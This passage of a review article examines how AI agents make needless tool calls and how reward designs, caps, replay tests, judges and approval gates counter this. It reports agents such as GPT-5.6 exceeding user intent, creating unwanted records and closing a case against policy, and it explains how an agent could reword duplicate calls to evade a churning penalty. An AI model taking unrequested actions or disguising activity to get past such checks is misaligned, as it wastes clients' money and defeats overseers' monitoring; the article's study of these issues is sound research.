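| 0 (standard GRPO) | 75.4% |
| 0.10 | 76.5% |
| 0.15 | 77.7% |
| 0.20 | 75.8% |

Choosing the best weight on the same benchmarks used to report the result inflates it a little, but even the worst of the three weights beat training without a charge on average. This suggests that some of the original calls made answers worse. The researchers also discouraged tool use by removing worked examples that the starting model could reliably solve without tools, and by telling the model in the system prompt to minimise unnecessary calls. A developer who copied only the charge might therefore not get close to 2 percent.

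### Paying for tools only where they help

Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolVision*, measure which questions need tools before reinforcement learning begins. Their starting model attempts each question 16 times without tools. If it succeeds at most eight times, it tries eight more times with tools available, though it may still answer directly. The results determine a bonus for later training:

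- 0.5 if at least two of the eight attempts succeed with a tool and at most one succeeds without
- 0.2 if exactly one attempt succeeds with a tool
- 0 for ordinary questions, which the model answered correctly 9 to 15 times out of 16 in the first round

During training, a run earns the bonus if it answers correctly, uses at least one tool and causes no tool errors. The only charge is 0.05 for each call beyond the sixth, whether or not the answer is right. This charge applied to just 0.15 percent of runs, so nearly all of the incentive came from the bonus.

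This still tests whether a call is worth making, but the comparison is done in advance. It also improves on the uniform bonuses that led to empty code in the experiments described earlier. When Mao and colleagues gave a bonus of 0.2 for every successful run with a tool, the model performed more pointless operations, such as displaying an unchanged image again, and did worse on all nine benchmarks. On one benchmark it scored 50.6 percent, down from 54.4 percent before reinforcement learning, while ToolVision scored 68.7 percent. With no bonus, tool use fell to zero.

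The measurement never directly compares success rates with and without tools. A question that the model answered correctly in eight of 16 attempts without tools, but in only two of eight with tools available, could still earn the largest bonus if the model used them in nearly all eight. Mao and colleagues reply that a model that knows the answer would simply give it, since tool use is not rewarded at that stage, but this may not hold for models that already use tools by habit. The bonuses also stay fixed during training, so a question can keep its bonus after the model has learned to answer it without tools.

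### How the designs differ

| Design | Charges wrong runs? | Size of the charge | When it starts | Calls it charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat charge | Yes | Fixed | Immediately | All |
| OTC, GRPO version | No | Relative to the fewest calls in a correct run | With the first correct run | Those beyond the fewest |
| EAPO | No | Relative to the fewest, and smaller on hard questions | Grows as more runs succeed | Those beyond the fewest |
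| HDPO | No | Relative to other correct runs | With two correct runs | All, though only differences between runs matter |
| ToolVision | Yes | Fixed | Immediately | Those beyond six |

Penalizing the agent for each call even when its final answer is wrong makes sense for a client, who pays for calls whether or not they help. It also gives the agent a reason to stop when a task is hopeless. OTC, EAPO and HDPO don't penalize churning on failed tasks, because they give a well-formatted wrong answer the same score after 20 calls as after none.

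But in group-based training, charging failed runs for their calls can do more harm than good. Suppose four runs all fail, after 0, 1, 2 and 5 calls. Their rewards differ only by the charge, so their advantages are +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60, however small the charge is. Training then teaches the model to make no calls on questions it can't yet solve. Exempting failed runs seems better during training, even though it leaves some waste.

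A relative charge adapts to questions that need many calls, but one lucky guess can make necessary calls look wasteful. Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Translate-R1* with Qwen3-4B, which had to decide when to use a translation tool on tasks in 22 languages. They compared a flat charge and OTC with their own gated charge, which applies only when enough runs on the same question have succeeded without the tool.

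| Charge | Factual questions, low-resource languages | Maths, low-resource languages | Factual questions, high-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 48.7 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| OTC | 50.2 | 42.2 | 82.7 |
| Gated | 74.5 | 61.2 | 80.7 |

Translation helps most with low-resource languages because they have little text for a model to learn from. The gated charge lost one or two points where the model didn't need the tool and gained 10 to 26 where it did. A model trained with it matched the scores of one trained with no charge, at 66 percent of the tool cost. Changing the size of the other charges didn't fix them, and a relative charge without the gate failed in the same way.

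This is the best direct evidence that a charge should wait until the model can manage without the tool, although it comes from one small model and one kind of tool. Jayarao and colleagues did not test EAPO or HDPO. EAPO should be less affected by lucky guesses because it charges little when most runs fail. HDPO looks more vulnerable to them, since two correct runs are enough to trigger its full charge.

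Charging only for needless calls is the most attractive option in principle, but it requires deciding how many calls a task needs. Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025), in *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, knew the expected number for each training question, so they could reduce the reward for any excess. Under milder penalties, their models had added calls as a hedge because redundant ones still earned a little reward. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) lets the agent make more calls without penalty as the task gets more complex, because a fixed limit punished legitimate exploration. Removing this part of the reward lowered scores by about nine points across three benchmarks. Outside such prepared tasks, developers rarely know the right number, which is why OTC and EAPO estimate it from the agent's own runs.

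### Calls that differ in cost and risk

All of these methods treat every call the same. Suppose a web search costs a cent and a query to a specialist database costs $2. A flat charge of about $1, the average, would discourage worthwhile searches and encourage database queries that aren't worth $2. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) instead gives each tool its own price, which can change from one request to the next. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* also sets a separate charge for each tool.

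Unnecessary actions can inconvenience the user as well as cost money. *RideWay* (2026) estimates separate penalties for an unnecessary tool call and an unnecessary question to the user by asking people which of two successful runs they prefer. An extra question makes the user wait or repeat herself, while an extra call may be a useful check. The method counts only actions beyond what each task needs, so it doesn't penalise tasks that are naturally long.

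Charging only for calls encourages an agent to pack many searches into one script, and it could also lead the agent to write long reasoning, which costs money too. Chen and colleagues checked for longer writing and found that the model trained with EAPO wrote less than one trained with standard GRPO.

Risk is harder to include in the charge. Reading a file and deleting it each take one call, but only the deletion can destroy a client's work. In theory, the charge for a call should include its expected harm, which is the chance of damage multiplied by the cost of that damage. If a trade has a 1 percent chance of an error that would cost the client $5,000, the charge should include $50 for that risk. A flat charge leaves out the risk and is the same for checking the order as for placing it, so an agent trying to save calls may place the trade without checking. Where the possible harm is severe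 or hard to estimate, a developer may do better to require approval for the action than to guess at a charge.

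## The case for keeping the reward and supervising the activity

Outcome rewards, step rewards and penalties all require training the model differently. A company that rents a finished model can't do that, and it usually can't change how the vendor bills either. Supporters of supervision expect these incentives to last, just as brokers' commissions have outlasted decades of churning cases. They would leave the reward alone, watch what the agent does, and limit or stop it when it does too much.

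Supervision depends on telling needless actions from useful ones, which is difficult. In an invented example log, a customer has written in with a new address, and the agent has to correct the address in her record and close her support ticket.

| Call | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 | Read the ticket |
| 2 | Read the customer record |
| 3 | Write the new address |
| 4 | Read the customer record |
| 5 | Write the same address again |
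| 6 | Set the ticket to "closed" |
| 7 | Set the ticket to "open" |
| 8 | Set the ticket to "closed" |
| 9 | Create a second ticket, marked "no action needed" |
| 10 | Read the first ticket |

Calls 5, 7, 8 and 9 did nothing for the customer. Calls 4 and 10 were reasonable checks. A person can see this quickly in a log of ten calls, but nobody can read every log, and each of the automatic tests gets something wrong.

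### Deleting a step and replaying the run

The most direct way to test whether an action was needless is to remove it and see whether the task still succeeds. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this test for agents doing simulated household chores and online shopping. Its program takes a successful run, deletes one step along with any later steps that become impossible without it, and carries out the remaining recorded actions. If the task still succeeds, the deleted steps were redundant, and the program leaves them out while it tests the next step.

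Wen and colleagues point out that a step may be unnecessary even if the task fails without it. In the sample log, deleting only call 8 leaves the ticket open, but the agent needed call 8 only to undo call 7. Testing call 7 first avoids mistaking call 8 for a necessary step, so the result can depend on the order of the tests.

The bigger problem is with steps that gather information. If the program deletes call 1, the replay still succeeds, because the recorded call 3 already contains the new address. The test would label reading the ticket as needless, although the agent couldn't have known the address without it. Wen and colleagues therefore don't test such steps and count them all as necessary. This is sensible for household chores, but the test then can't detect needless searches, the obvious way for a research agent to churn.

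The alternative is to let the agent continue by itself after the deletion. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from a list of search results and reruns the agent from that point. It finds that a document's usefulness on its own does not predict its effect on the rest of the run, so a supervisor can't skip the rerun and judge only whether each document looks relevant.

However, reruns can end differently by chance. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, took 62 failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office, returned each to a random step, repeated the agent's own action and let it continue. Although they had changed nothing, 27.7 percent of the reruns succeeded, so they compare every altered rerun with reruns of the original action. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), a web agent chose the same action in its original and altered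 runs only 28 percent of the time one step after the deletion, so a supervisor who compares the two runs is soon comparing different routes through the website.

Averaging over reruns solves this, but it takes many of them. Suppose an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time with or without a certain call. With five reruns of each kind, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of about 25 points, so a call that makes no difference could easily look valuable or harmful. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 128 reruns of each kind for every call tested. The test also needs a copy of the environment, because some actions, such as emailing a real customer, can't be undone. These requirements make it better suited to occasional audits than to daily supervision.

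### Comparing with runs that did less

Some of the training methods described earlier compare runs with and without a tool. A supervisor could use the same comparison to decide which jobs should come with a search tool. But the comparison measures only the tool's overall effect. If searching raises success from 60 to 90 percent and the agent searches five times, the comparison doesn't show whether two searches would have been enough. An agent that has learned to rely on a tool may also do unusually badly without it, which makes the tool look more necessary than it is.

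A stricter test compares a run with the shortest one that could have succeeded. *DetourBench* (2026) does this with artificial tasks small enough for a program to search every route. Five models each attempted 25 tasks three times. The last two columns give the average share of actions in successful runs.

| Model | Success | Actions beyond the minimum | Duplicate or invalid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
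| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 11.0% | 2.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 13.9% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.3% | 19.7% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 60.0% | 19.4% | 4.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.7% | 16.4% | 3.4% |

Duplicates and invalid calls made up only about 12 to 24 percent of the excess. On one task with a minimum of 15 actions, Claude averaged 17.0 and GLM 21.7, and neither repeated a call or made an invalid one. GLM's additional actions were valid but involved irrelevant records. A supervisor who counted duplicates would have rated the two models as equally efficient.

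The minimum is a harsh standard because it assumes an agent that already knows where everything is. An agent that opens two similar records before finding the right one has exceeded the minimum without doing anything unreasonable. *DetourBench* acknowledges this and does not treat all of the excess as waste. For most real jobs, nobody can calculate the minimum.

### Asking a model to judge

A model can assess each call from a log, without replaying the run. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) had one model examine 221 runs by two other models on GAIA, a set of research questions that require several tools. It classified 68 percent of the calls as removable, meaning the agent could have skipped them or merged them with a neighbouring call.

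A later experiment gives some support to that seemingly implausible figure. In a second round of labelling, the judge marked 61 percent of the calls by the smaller, 9-billion-parameter model as removable. When Ye and colleagues then trained that model to make fewer calls, it made 59 percent fewer, and its success rate barely changed, from 40.2 to 39.8 percent. The judge was roughly right about how many calls the model could do without on these questions. It was less reliable about which ones, since it had labelled 21 percent of the calls that disappeared as necessary.

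In the second round, the judge could see the correct answer and the whole run, so it could mistake reasonable checks and dead ends for needless calls. Ye and colleagues compared the judge with a simple rule that flags near-duplicate calls, and the judge rated 99.8 percent of the flagged calls removable. But near-duplicates are the easy cases, so the comparison gives little reason to trust the judge on a search that was new, relevant and unsuccessful.

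Wen and colleagues trained a small model to predict the results of their deletion test, so that judging takes little compute. On successful runs, its predictions matched the test's results 95 percent of the time for household chores and 88 percent for shopping. A model trained this way also learns the test's flaws, including the assumption that every search is necessary.

### Counting marks in the log

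The easiest method is to count patterns that often accompany needless action. In the sample log, calls 4, 5, 8 and 10 exactly duplicate earlier calls. But two of those are the reasonable checks, and counting duplicates misses call 7, which reopened the ticket, and call 9, which created an unwanted ticket.

Different calls can also return the same information. *TraceLite* (2026) examined runs by GPT-5.6 Luna on coding tasks and found that 41.75 percent of the results overlapped with another result in the same run. In one example, two different operations returned the same list of code changes. Counting identical results would catch this duplication, which counting identical calls would miss, but it would also flag a check that found nothing wrong.

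Even the number of calls can be misleading. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) reports that in verl, a software library for training agents, a measurement whose name ends in "tool_calls" is a time in seconds. The researchers also had to move their own counter because it included program runs made by the grader.

The largest study of such marks is Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, from July 2026. It compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, on 711 office tasks in six fields, including airlines, logistics and banking. Each model attempted each task five times. A run succeeded only if it left the database exactly as an expert had specified, so the extra ticket in the sample log would have made the run fail.

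| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 65.7% | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Extra high | 66.2% | 62.2% | 59.5% |

Success fell in all four comparisons, while the marks of surplus activity rose.

| Mark | What counts | Rate for GPT-5.5 | Rise with GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | An exact repeat of an earlier call | 19% | 4.8 to 8.5 points |
| Reversal | A write that restores a value the agent had written and then changed | – | 1.8 to 3.8 points |
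| Continued writing | A further write after the agent has read again | 25% | 7.8 to 12.0 points |
| Extra record | A record in the final database that should not exist | 7% | 2.6 to 4.3 points |

In one airline task, GPT-5.6 updated a customer's contact details correctly, then created a ticket that needed no action. In another task, it recorded an injury at a restaurant and alerted the right people, then closed the case even though the policy required it to stay open.

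Needless actions explain only part of the drop in success rates. At medium effort, extra records and similar side effects accounted for 2.3 points of Sol's 3.7-point rise in failures, but only 2.2 of Terra's 8.7. Toloka also reviewed the 123 cases in which a task went from at least four successes in five attempts to at most one. Needless actions were the main fault in 39 to 43 of these cases, depending on the review, and a wrong value was the main fault in another 30 or 31. The two faults together account for 56 to 60 percent of the cases, slightly less than the "two-thirds" in Toloka's summary. In one case the agent correctly calculated a refund of $662 but then paid $697, an error that none of the four marks is designed to catch.

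Toloka sells evaluations, and its *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* promotes its private benchmark for agents, so Toloka gains if companies distrust public rankings. It did publish many checks on its result, including one showing that all four declines remain when any one field is left out. A more serious problem is that Toloka tested GPT-5.5 in April and May but GPT-5.6 in July, and it can't rule out that something changed in the services behind the models.

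OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 similarly reports that, in the company's own tests of coding agents, the new models showed a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. But neither source shows which training reward, if any, caused the change. The cause could be a reward for extra calls, a reward for thoroughness, or a failure to recognise when the work is complete.

Evidence on newer models is patchier. In its developer guidance for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that the model may run broader tests than small coding tasks require, but it gives no figures. The *DetourBench* results, from August to November 2026, include more recent models than Toloka's, but they don't compare any model with its predecessor.

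### The broker ratios for agents

Regulators measure trading against the size of the account, with the turnover rate and the cost-to-equity ratio. An agent has no account, but a supervisor can measure its activity against the value of the job and the number of changes it required:

Cost-to-value ratio = cost of the run ÷ value of the result

Repeated-write ratio = repeated writes ÷ records that needed changing

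Suppose each call in the sample log costs $0.20, including the tokens, and the finished job is worth $4 to the company. Ten calls cost $2, so the cost-to-value ratio is 50 percent. Calls 5, 7 and 8 each wrote to a record the agent had already changed. Two records needed changing, so the repeated-write ratio is 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5. Without the four needless calls, the ratios would be 30 percent and zero.

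Call 9 created a new record instead of rewriting an old one, so the supervisor has to count it separately. If the company pays someone $1 to delete the extra ticket, the agent's work is worth only $3 and the cost-to-value ratio rises to 67 percent.

These ratios have no accepted guideposts like FINRA's. A company could start by comparing each run with the median for the same kind of job, since a single limit for all jobs would flag the wrong ones. Suppose an inventor asks an agent whether anyone has patented her new hinge. The agent makes 200 calls, which cost $40, and 20 of them reopen documents to compare details. It reports finding no earlier patent, and that report is worth $60 to her. The cost-to-value ratio is 67 percent, as high as in the badly run address job, and the log contains 20 duplicates. The repeated-write ratio is undefined because no record needed changing.

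The other tests would do no better here. The inventor was paying for a thorough search, and 200 empty results are better evidence than five that there is nothing to find. But each search would look unnecessary under these tests, because deleting any one leaves the answer the same and a judge with hindsight can see that none of them found anything.

Extra searching helps on hard questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. An agent was right 18.7 percent of the time when it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, and 24.6 percent when it kept making new attempts until its budget ran out and a model then chose the best answer. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, Claude Opus 4.8 used the most tokens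 and also got the best score.

*ClawForge* (2026), a test of command-line work, gives mixed evidence on whether extra steps are useful. On its longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 to 20 steps, about twice as many as GPT-5.4, and it was more accurate on several groups of tasks. But extra steps in these tests were often repeated inspections and redundant queries. A high step count is therefore a reason to review a run, but it is not enough to fault the run.

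### Showing the agent a budget

Catching churning afterwards doesn't return the money, so supporters of supervision also want limits that act during the run. The mildest is to tell the agent how many calls it may make. Liu and colleagues gave agents a running count of the calls they had used and had left, with some advice on how to spend them. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, the results were:

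| Agent | Limit per tool | Correct | Searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No count shown | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| No count shown | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ |
| No count shown | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| Count shown | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

With the count and a limit of 10, the agent matched the accuracy of one with a limit of 100 at about two thirds of the cost. But at the same limit of 10, the agent that saw the count searched slightly more and cost more than the one that didn't. Liu and colleagues designed the count to help agents use their budgets well, and in some experiments they also urged agents with calls left to keep searching. Showing an agent a limit far above what a job needs could encourage the activity that a supervisor wants to prevent.

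Ye and colleagues got a worse result when they only stated a budget in the prompt. Their 9-billion-parameter model made 8.50 calls instead of 8.26, and its success rate fell from 40.2 to 35.4 percent. Liu and colleagues' models were more capable and received an updated count after every call. Either difference could explain why their agents did better.

### Hard caps

A hard cap works even if the agent ignores it, but it can end a run just before it succeeds. *DetourBench* capped each run at 1.5 times the minimum number of actions, so a task that needed 12 had a cap of 18. Of the 99 failed runs, 95 hit the cap. In 47 of those, the agent was within two actions of the goal, so the client would have paid for nearly all the work without getting a completed task. Only 7.6 percent of the actions in the capped runs were duplicates or invalid.

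Ye and colleagues saw the opposite pattern with a cap of 20 calls. Their untrained 9-billion-parameter model reached the cap in 15.6 percent of runs and almost always answered those questions incorrectly. Many of these runs ended in a loop of near-identical calls, so a lower cap would have saved money with little loss of accuracy.

A good cap should depend on what the agent's recent actions have produced. A supervisor could stop a run after three near-identical calls that return nothing new, but allow a few more actions when the agent is still finding new information. *W&D* (2026) softens the cap by prompting its research agent, once it reaches the limit, to answer with whatever it has found, so the client gets at least something for the money.

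The supervisor also has to know what the cap counts. Cloudflare's *GPT-5.6 Sol* shows a setting for the maximum number of tool calls. But according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 can write a program that calls many tools and passes results between them. A cap that counted such a program as one action would hardly limit the agent. Limits on turns have the same weakness. Claude Opus 4.8 needed only about 103 turns per task in *OSWorld 2.0*, partly because it could take several actions in each turn.

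### Approval before irreversible actions

For refunds, trades and deletions, a supervisor can require approval before the action takes place. Canale and Soulis tested this with AI models as supervisors. Before each refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or final sign-off, the supervisor saw the run so far and could replace the proposed action, but only once per run. It did not know whether the run would succeed.

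The best supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, stepped in on 59 of 62 runs that were heading for failure, which raised their success rate by 45.5 percentage points compared with letting the agent repeat its own action. Gemini also stepped in on two of 25 runs that were going well, while GPT-6 Luna did so on eight. These false alarms did little harm because the agents usually finished the job anyway.

False alarms would matter more where failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are heading for failure. If Gemini's rates held, it would intervene in about 48 of those runs and in 76 of the 950 good ones, so most interventions would be unnecessary. If each one meant waiting for a person's approval, staff might soon start approving everything.

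Supervision also costs money. Gemini generated about 59,000 tokens per run to make its decisions, which is far too many for a job like the address change. The experiment tested mistakes rather than churning, because Canale and Soulis excluded runs that failed by running out of steps. A supervisor who looks at one action at a time could miss churning for the same reason Harrison did at Reid & Rudiger. An approval request should therefore show the running totals of costs and writes as well as the next action.

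### Stopping at the target state

Toloka recommends using a program to check whether the database has reached the required state, and blocking further changes once it has. In the sample log, the agent reached that state at call 6. The rule would have blocked calls 7, 8 and 9 but still allowed the final check, since reading changes nothing. It would also have kept the agent from wrongly closing the injury case.

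This limit is the most precise because it doesn't require anyone to judge individual calls. It works only if someone can write down the correct final state before the agent starts. That is feasible for a change of address and harder for a refund that depends on a long policy. The patent search has no final state to check, because more searching only increases confidence that there is nothing to find.

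### When a warning mark becomes a training target

If a developer finds many duplicates in the logs and penalises them in training, the agent can raise its score by disguising them, much as Cheng and colleagues' maths model did with near-synonyms.

Ye and colleagues' reward has a gap of this kind. It compares the number of calls with a budget estimated for each task, and counts a repeated call twice. For a correct run that finds all the required evidence, at the middle setting, the reward is

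1 + 0.5 × tanh(1 − charged calls ÷ budget)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero. Their diagnosis of the logs looked for near-duplicates, but the reward recognises only exact ones, so changing a word or two in a search avoids the surcharge. With a budget of four calls:

| Run | Charged calls | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Four useful calls | 4 | 1.00 |
| The same four and a reworded repeat | 5 | 0.88 |
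| The same four and an exact repeat | 6 | 0.77 |

An agent that rewords a duplicate call recovers almost half of the lost reward without finding anything new. It still earns the most by leaving the call out, because the reward function penalizes every call. Ye and colleagues don't report that their models learned to reword. If the reward function penalized only exact duplicates, the reworded call would carry no penalty.

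Training against one sign of churning can reduce that sign much more than it reduces overall waste, so tracking only that sign can make the problem look almost solved. *Making Every Tool Call Count* added a penalty for repeatedly collecting the same evidence, and the share of such calls fell from 13.5 to 1.0 percent. Yet about 21 percent of the trained model's calls were still unnecessary or went unused, most often because the model had chosen the wrong tool.

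A supervisor can keep a measure of churning, such as the number of duplicate actions, reliable by leaving it out of the training reward, so that training gives the agent no reason to evade it. This advantage over rules against padding is hard to preserve. If a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest detected duplicates, the choice favours versions that disguise duplicates as well as versions that make fewer. Auditing a random sample of runs by a different method, such as deleting actions and replaying the run, would help tell the two apart.

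## Do agents rewarded only for outcomes still act needlessly?

An agent rewarded only for outcomes earns nothing for taking an action, but it loses nothing either. With the charge α set to zero, a call raises the agent's expected reward if it improves the chance of success at all, even from 0.97 to 0.98. The agent therefore has reason to make extra calls that only occasionally rescue an answer. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, derive the same condition and conclude that overuse is rational for a model that isn't penalized for the computing it uses.

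An outcome reward favours a call that helps slightly, even if the client would rather save the money. It neither encourages nor discourages a call that changes nothing, and it discourages a call that makes answers worse. So the theory predicts that agents will make more slightly helpful calls than the client wants, but not that they will go on calling forever.

### Easy and hard problems

Zeng and colleagues first had each model attempt maths problems eight times without tools. A problem counted as easy for that model if it was right at least half the time, and hard otherwise. They then gave the model a Python interpreter, let it decide when to use it, and ran eight more attempts. These are the averages on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school problems:

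| Models | Easy, no tools | Easy, with tools | Calls per easy problem | Hard, no tools | Hard, with tools | Calls per hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models | 93.2% | 86.4% | 0.53 | 16.4% | 46.0% | 0.58 |
| Four models trained for tool use | 93.2% | 89.9% | 1.42 | 18.3% | 29.1% | 1.57 |
| Six open models | 95.8% | 81.3% | 0.86 | 14.1% | 15.6% | 0.93 |

The models called tools almost as often on problems they could already solve as on problems they couldn't. Gemini 3 Pro made 0.86 calls per easy problem and 0.88 per hard one. Tools raised its accuracy on the hard problems from 11.9 to 62.9 percent, but its accuracy on the easy ones fell from 98.0 to 86.5 percent.

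In some cases, the needless calls can't account for all of the lost accuracy. On easy competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.13 calls and lost 24 points of accuracy. Even if every call had ruined a correct answer, the calls would account for only 13 points. Something else about offering the tool, perhaps the longer prompt, must have caused part of the drop. Some of the change also comes from the sorting, because a model that got lucky in its first eight attempts at a problem will tend to do worse in the next eight, with or without tools, and an unlucky one will tend to do better.

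Claude Haiku 4.5's result also looks odd. It failed 959 of the 1,319 grade-school problems without tools, which may reflect how the test read its answers more than its arithmetic. The developers of the frontier models in this comparison, which also included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, have since released newer ones, so the rates are for a past generation.

The models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools averaged 1.42 calls per easy problem, 65 percent more than the open models' 0.86. This is a comparison between different models, although the paper's introduction presents it as a rise during training. Most of the difference comes from one model, ReTool-32B, which made 3.09 calls per easy problem. The other three averaged 0.87, about the same as the open models. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that outcome rewards cause tool overuse.

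### What outcome-only training did to the number of calls

The training experiment is better evidence. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on worked examples of tool use, then rewarded them only for correct answers to maths problems. During this second stage, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 turns with tool calls per competition problem, with a limit of 16.

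A rise in calls doesn't prove that the new calls were needless, because the model was also learning to solve harder problems. So the researchers estimated a ceiling by having each model attempt every problem 1,024 times before the reinforcement learning and recording the most calls it used in reaching a correct answer. After training, the models exceeded that ceiling. This suggests that some calls were needless, but a model that has learned to solve new problems may need more calls than it did before training.

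In the more convincing test, Zeng and colleagues started from the outcome-trained models and deducted 0.05 per call from the reward for a correct answer, to see whether the models would lose accuracy. This method is similar to OTC and EAPO but simpler. The table gives the number of calls after each accuracy score. AIME is an American competition with 30 questions a year.

| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
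|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 60.7%, 1.5 calls | 10.4%, 1.4 calls | 2.9%, 1.5 calls |
| 7B, outcome only | 92.3%, 2.2 calls | 40.0%, 4.5 calls | 23.3%, 8.6 calls |
| 7B, with the charge | 92.4%, 0.3 calls | 35.8%, 2.3 calls | 24.2%, 2.5 calls |
| 32B, before training | 91.4%, 1.0 calls | 23.3%, 1.4 calls | 15.0%, 1.4 calls |
| 32B, outcome only | 94.1%, 0.5 calls | 56.9%, 3.2 calls | 54.7%, 4.1 calls |
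| 32B, with the charge | 94.9%, 0.1 calls | 59.2%, 1.5 calls | 53.3%, 1.7 calls |

On average, the charge cut calls by 66.7 percent for the smaller model and 60.7 percent for the larger one, though the call counts listed for the larger model give a cut of 58 percent. Average accuracy barely changed. On the grade-school problems, the 7B model could drop about 1.9 of its 2.2 calls and score the same, so those calls were needless. It lost four points on AIME 2024, which suggests that some of the other calls it dropped were useful, although with only 30 questions the difference could be chance. The researchers also doubled the number of attempts per question from 16 to 32, so the charge may not account for the whole reduction in calls.

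In the table, outcome-only training halved the larger model's calls on grade-school problems, from 1.0 to 0.5, and more than doubled them on competition problems, which is roughly what a client would want. In *DeepEyes*, described earlier, outcome-only training made a model give up its zoom tool altogether. The reward reinforces whatever behaviour accompanied success, so it doesn't push every model toward more calls. Even so, a penalty on calls could still remove half or more of those that remained.

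### Models that misjudge what they know

Zeng and colleagues propose a second cause, which would produce needless tool calls under almost any reward. A model acts on estimates of its chance of success with and without a tool. If it underestimates its chance without the tool or overestimates its chance with it, it will call the tool when there is nothing to gain.

To test this, they measured how often each model could solve a problem unaided, using 1,024 attempts per problem, and compared that with its tool use. Qwen3-8B made 2.2 calls per problem on those it could solve unaided more than 90 percent of the time. (In the first experiment, the same model made only 0.56 calls per problem on easy grade-school problems, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) On problems it could solve less than 20 percent of the time, it often made no calls, and the same was true of Gemini 3.

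This pattern is hard to explain as precaution alone. An agent that understood its own weaknesses and faced no penalty for calls would certainly make them where it was likely to fail, so not calling there looks like misjudgement.

The researchers then tried to correct the misjudgement with preference training, which trains a model to favour one response over another. Each pair contained two runs on the same question, and the preferred run was correct with few or no calls. ReTool-32B's calls fell by 82.8 percent and its accuracy rose by three points. On three test sets reported separately, its calls fell by about half. Qwen3-8B's calls fell by only 22.7 percent, and its accuracy fell by ten points on one competition test but rose by nearly seven on the other.

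These results show that a developer can teach a model to make fewer calls, but not that the model made so many because it misjudged what it knew. The training directly favoured short runs, much as a penalty on each call does, so a model could learn from such pairs to make fewer calls without learning anything about what it knows.

The two causes probably work together. When calls carry no penalty, even a tiny overestimate of a call's value is enough to trigger it. A penalty makes small overestimates harmless, but a model that is badly wrong about itself will still call.

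### Searching because of a label

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied another way an outcome-only reward can produce needless calls. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 maths problems, for which Python helps. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong answers 0. In each experiment, they added a meaningless cue to one kind of question, such as a made-up source label, "WEB_INDEX_742", at the start of every factual question.

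They then put the same cue on maths problems and counted the searches. Nobody needs to search the web to solve a grade-school sum.

| Cue on the factual questions in training | Searches on GSM8K, with and without cue | Searches on harder maths, with and without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 40.1% and 0.9% | 22.6% and 2.7% |
| "Reference" tag | 21.3% and 1.2% | 9.5% and 1.8% |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | 9.5% and 0.0% | 23.4% and 1.7% |

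The web-index label raised searching by as much as 39.2 points. The model had learned to search when it saw the label as well as when it needed a fact. The two always occurred together during training, so an outcome reward did not train it to distinguish them.

The model's competence seems to have made the shortcut possible. Over 30 training updates, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent, while its accuracy on maths stayed flat. When Yang and colleagues planted code-like cues on the maths problems instead, the cues did little to make the model run Python on factual questions. The model had not learned to use Python well, so it had no successful habit for a cue to trigger. The cue also had to suit the tool, since code-like cues planted on the factual questions, the task the model did learn, raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points.

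The researchers are cautious about the link with competence. The comparison involves only two tools, one small model and one training run per condition, and search and Python differ in other ways that could matter.

The shortcut also depended on how consistently the cue appeared with search. With the answer-tag cue, the shortcut was still strong when 80 percent of the training questions carrying the cue were factual, but almost gone at 70 percent. An outcome reward can therefore break a false association if the training data contains enough exceptions. But a developer can't add exceptions for a cue nobody has noticed, and a needless search followed by a correct answer doesn't show up in the accuracy figures.

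To fix this, Yang and colleagues had a small AI model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each call was necessary, and deducted 0.5 for each one that wasn't, so two needless calls cancelled out a correct answer. In the models trained with the three search cues, the cue's effect fell to 0.3 points or less, and accuracy held up. The result is impressive, but the judge's instructions count double-checking as unnecessary, so this penalty would also suppress checks that a sensible client wants. The results also cover only maths problems where the right number of searches was zero, so we can't tell whether the model still searched when it should.

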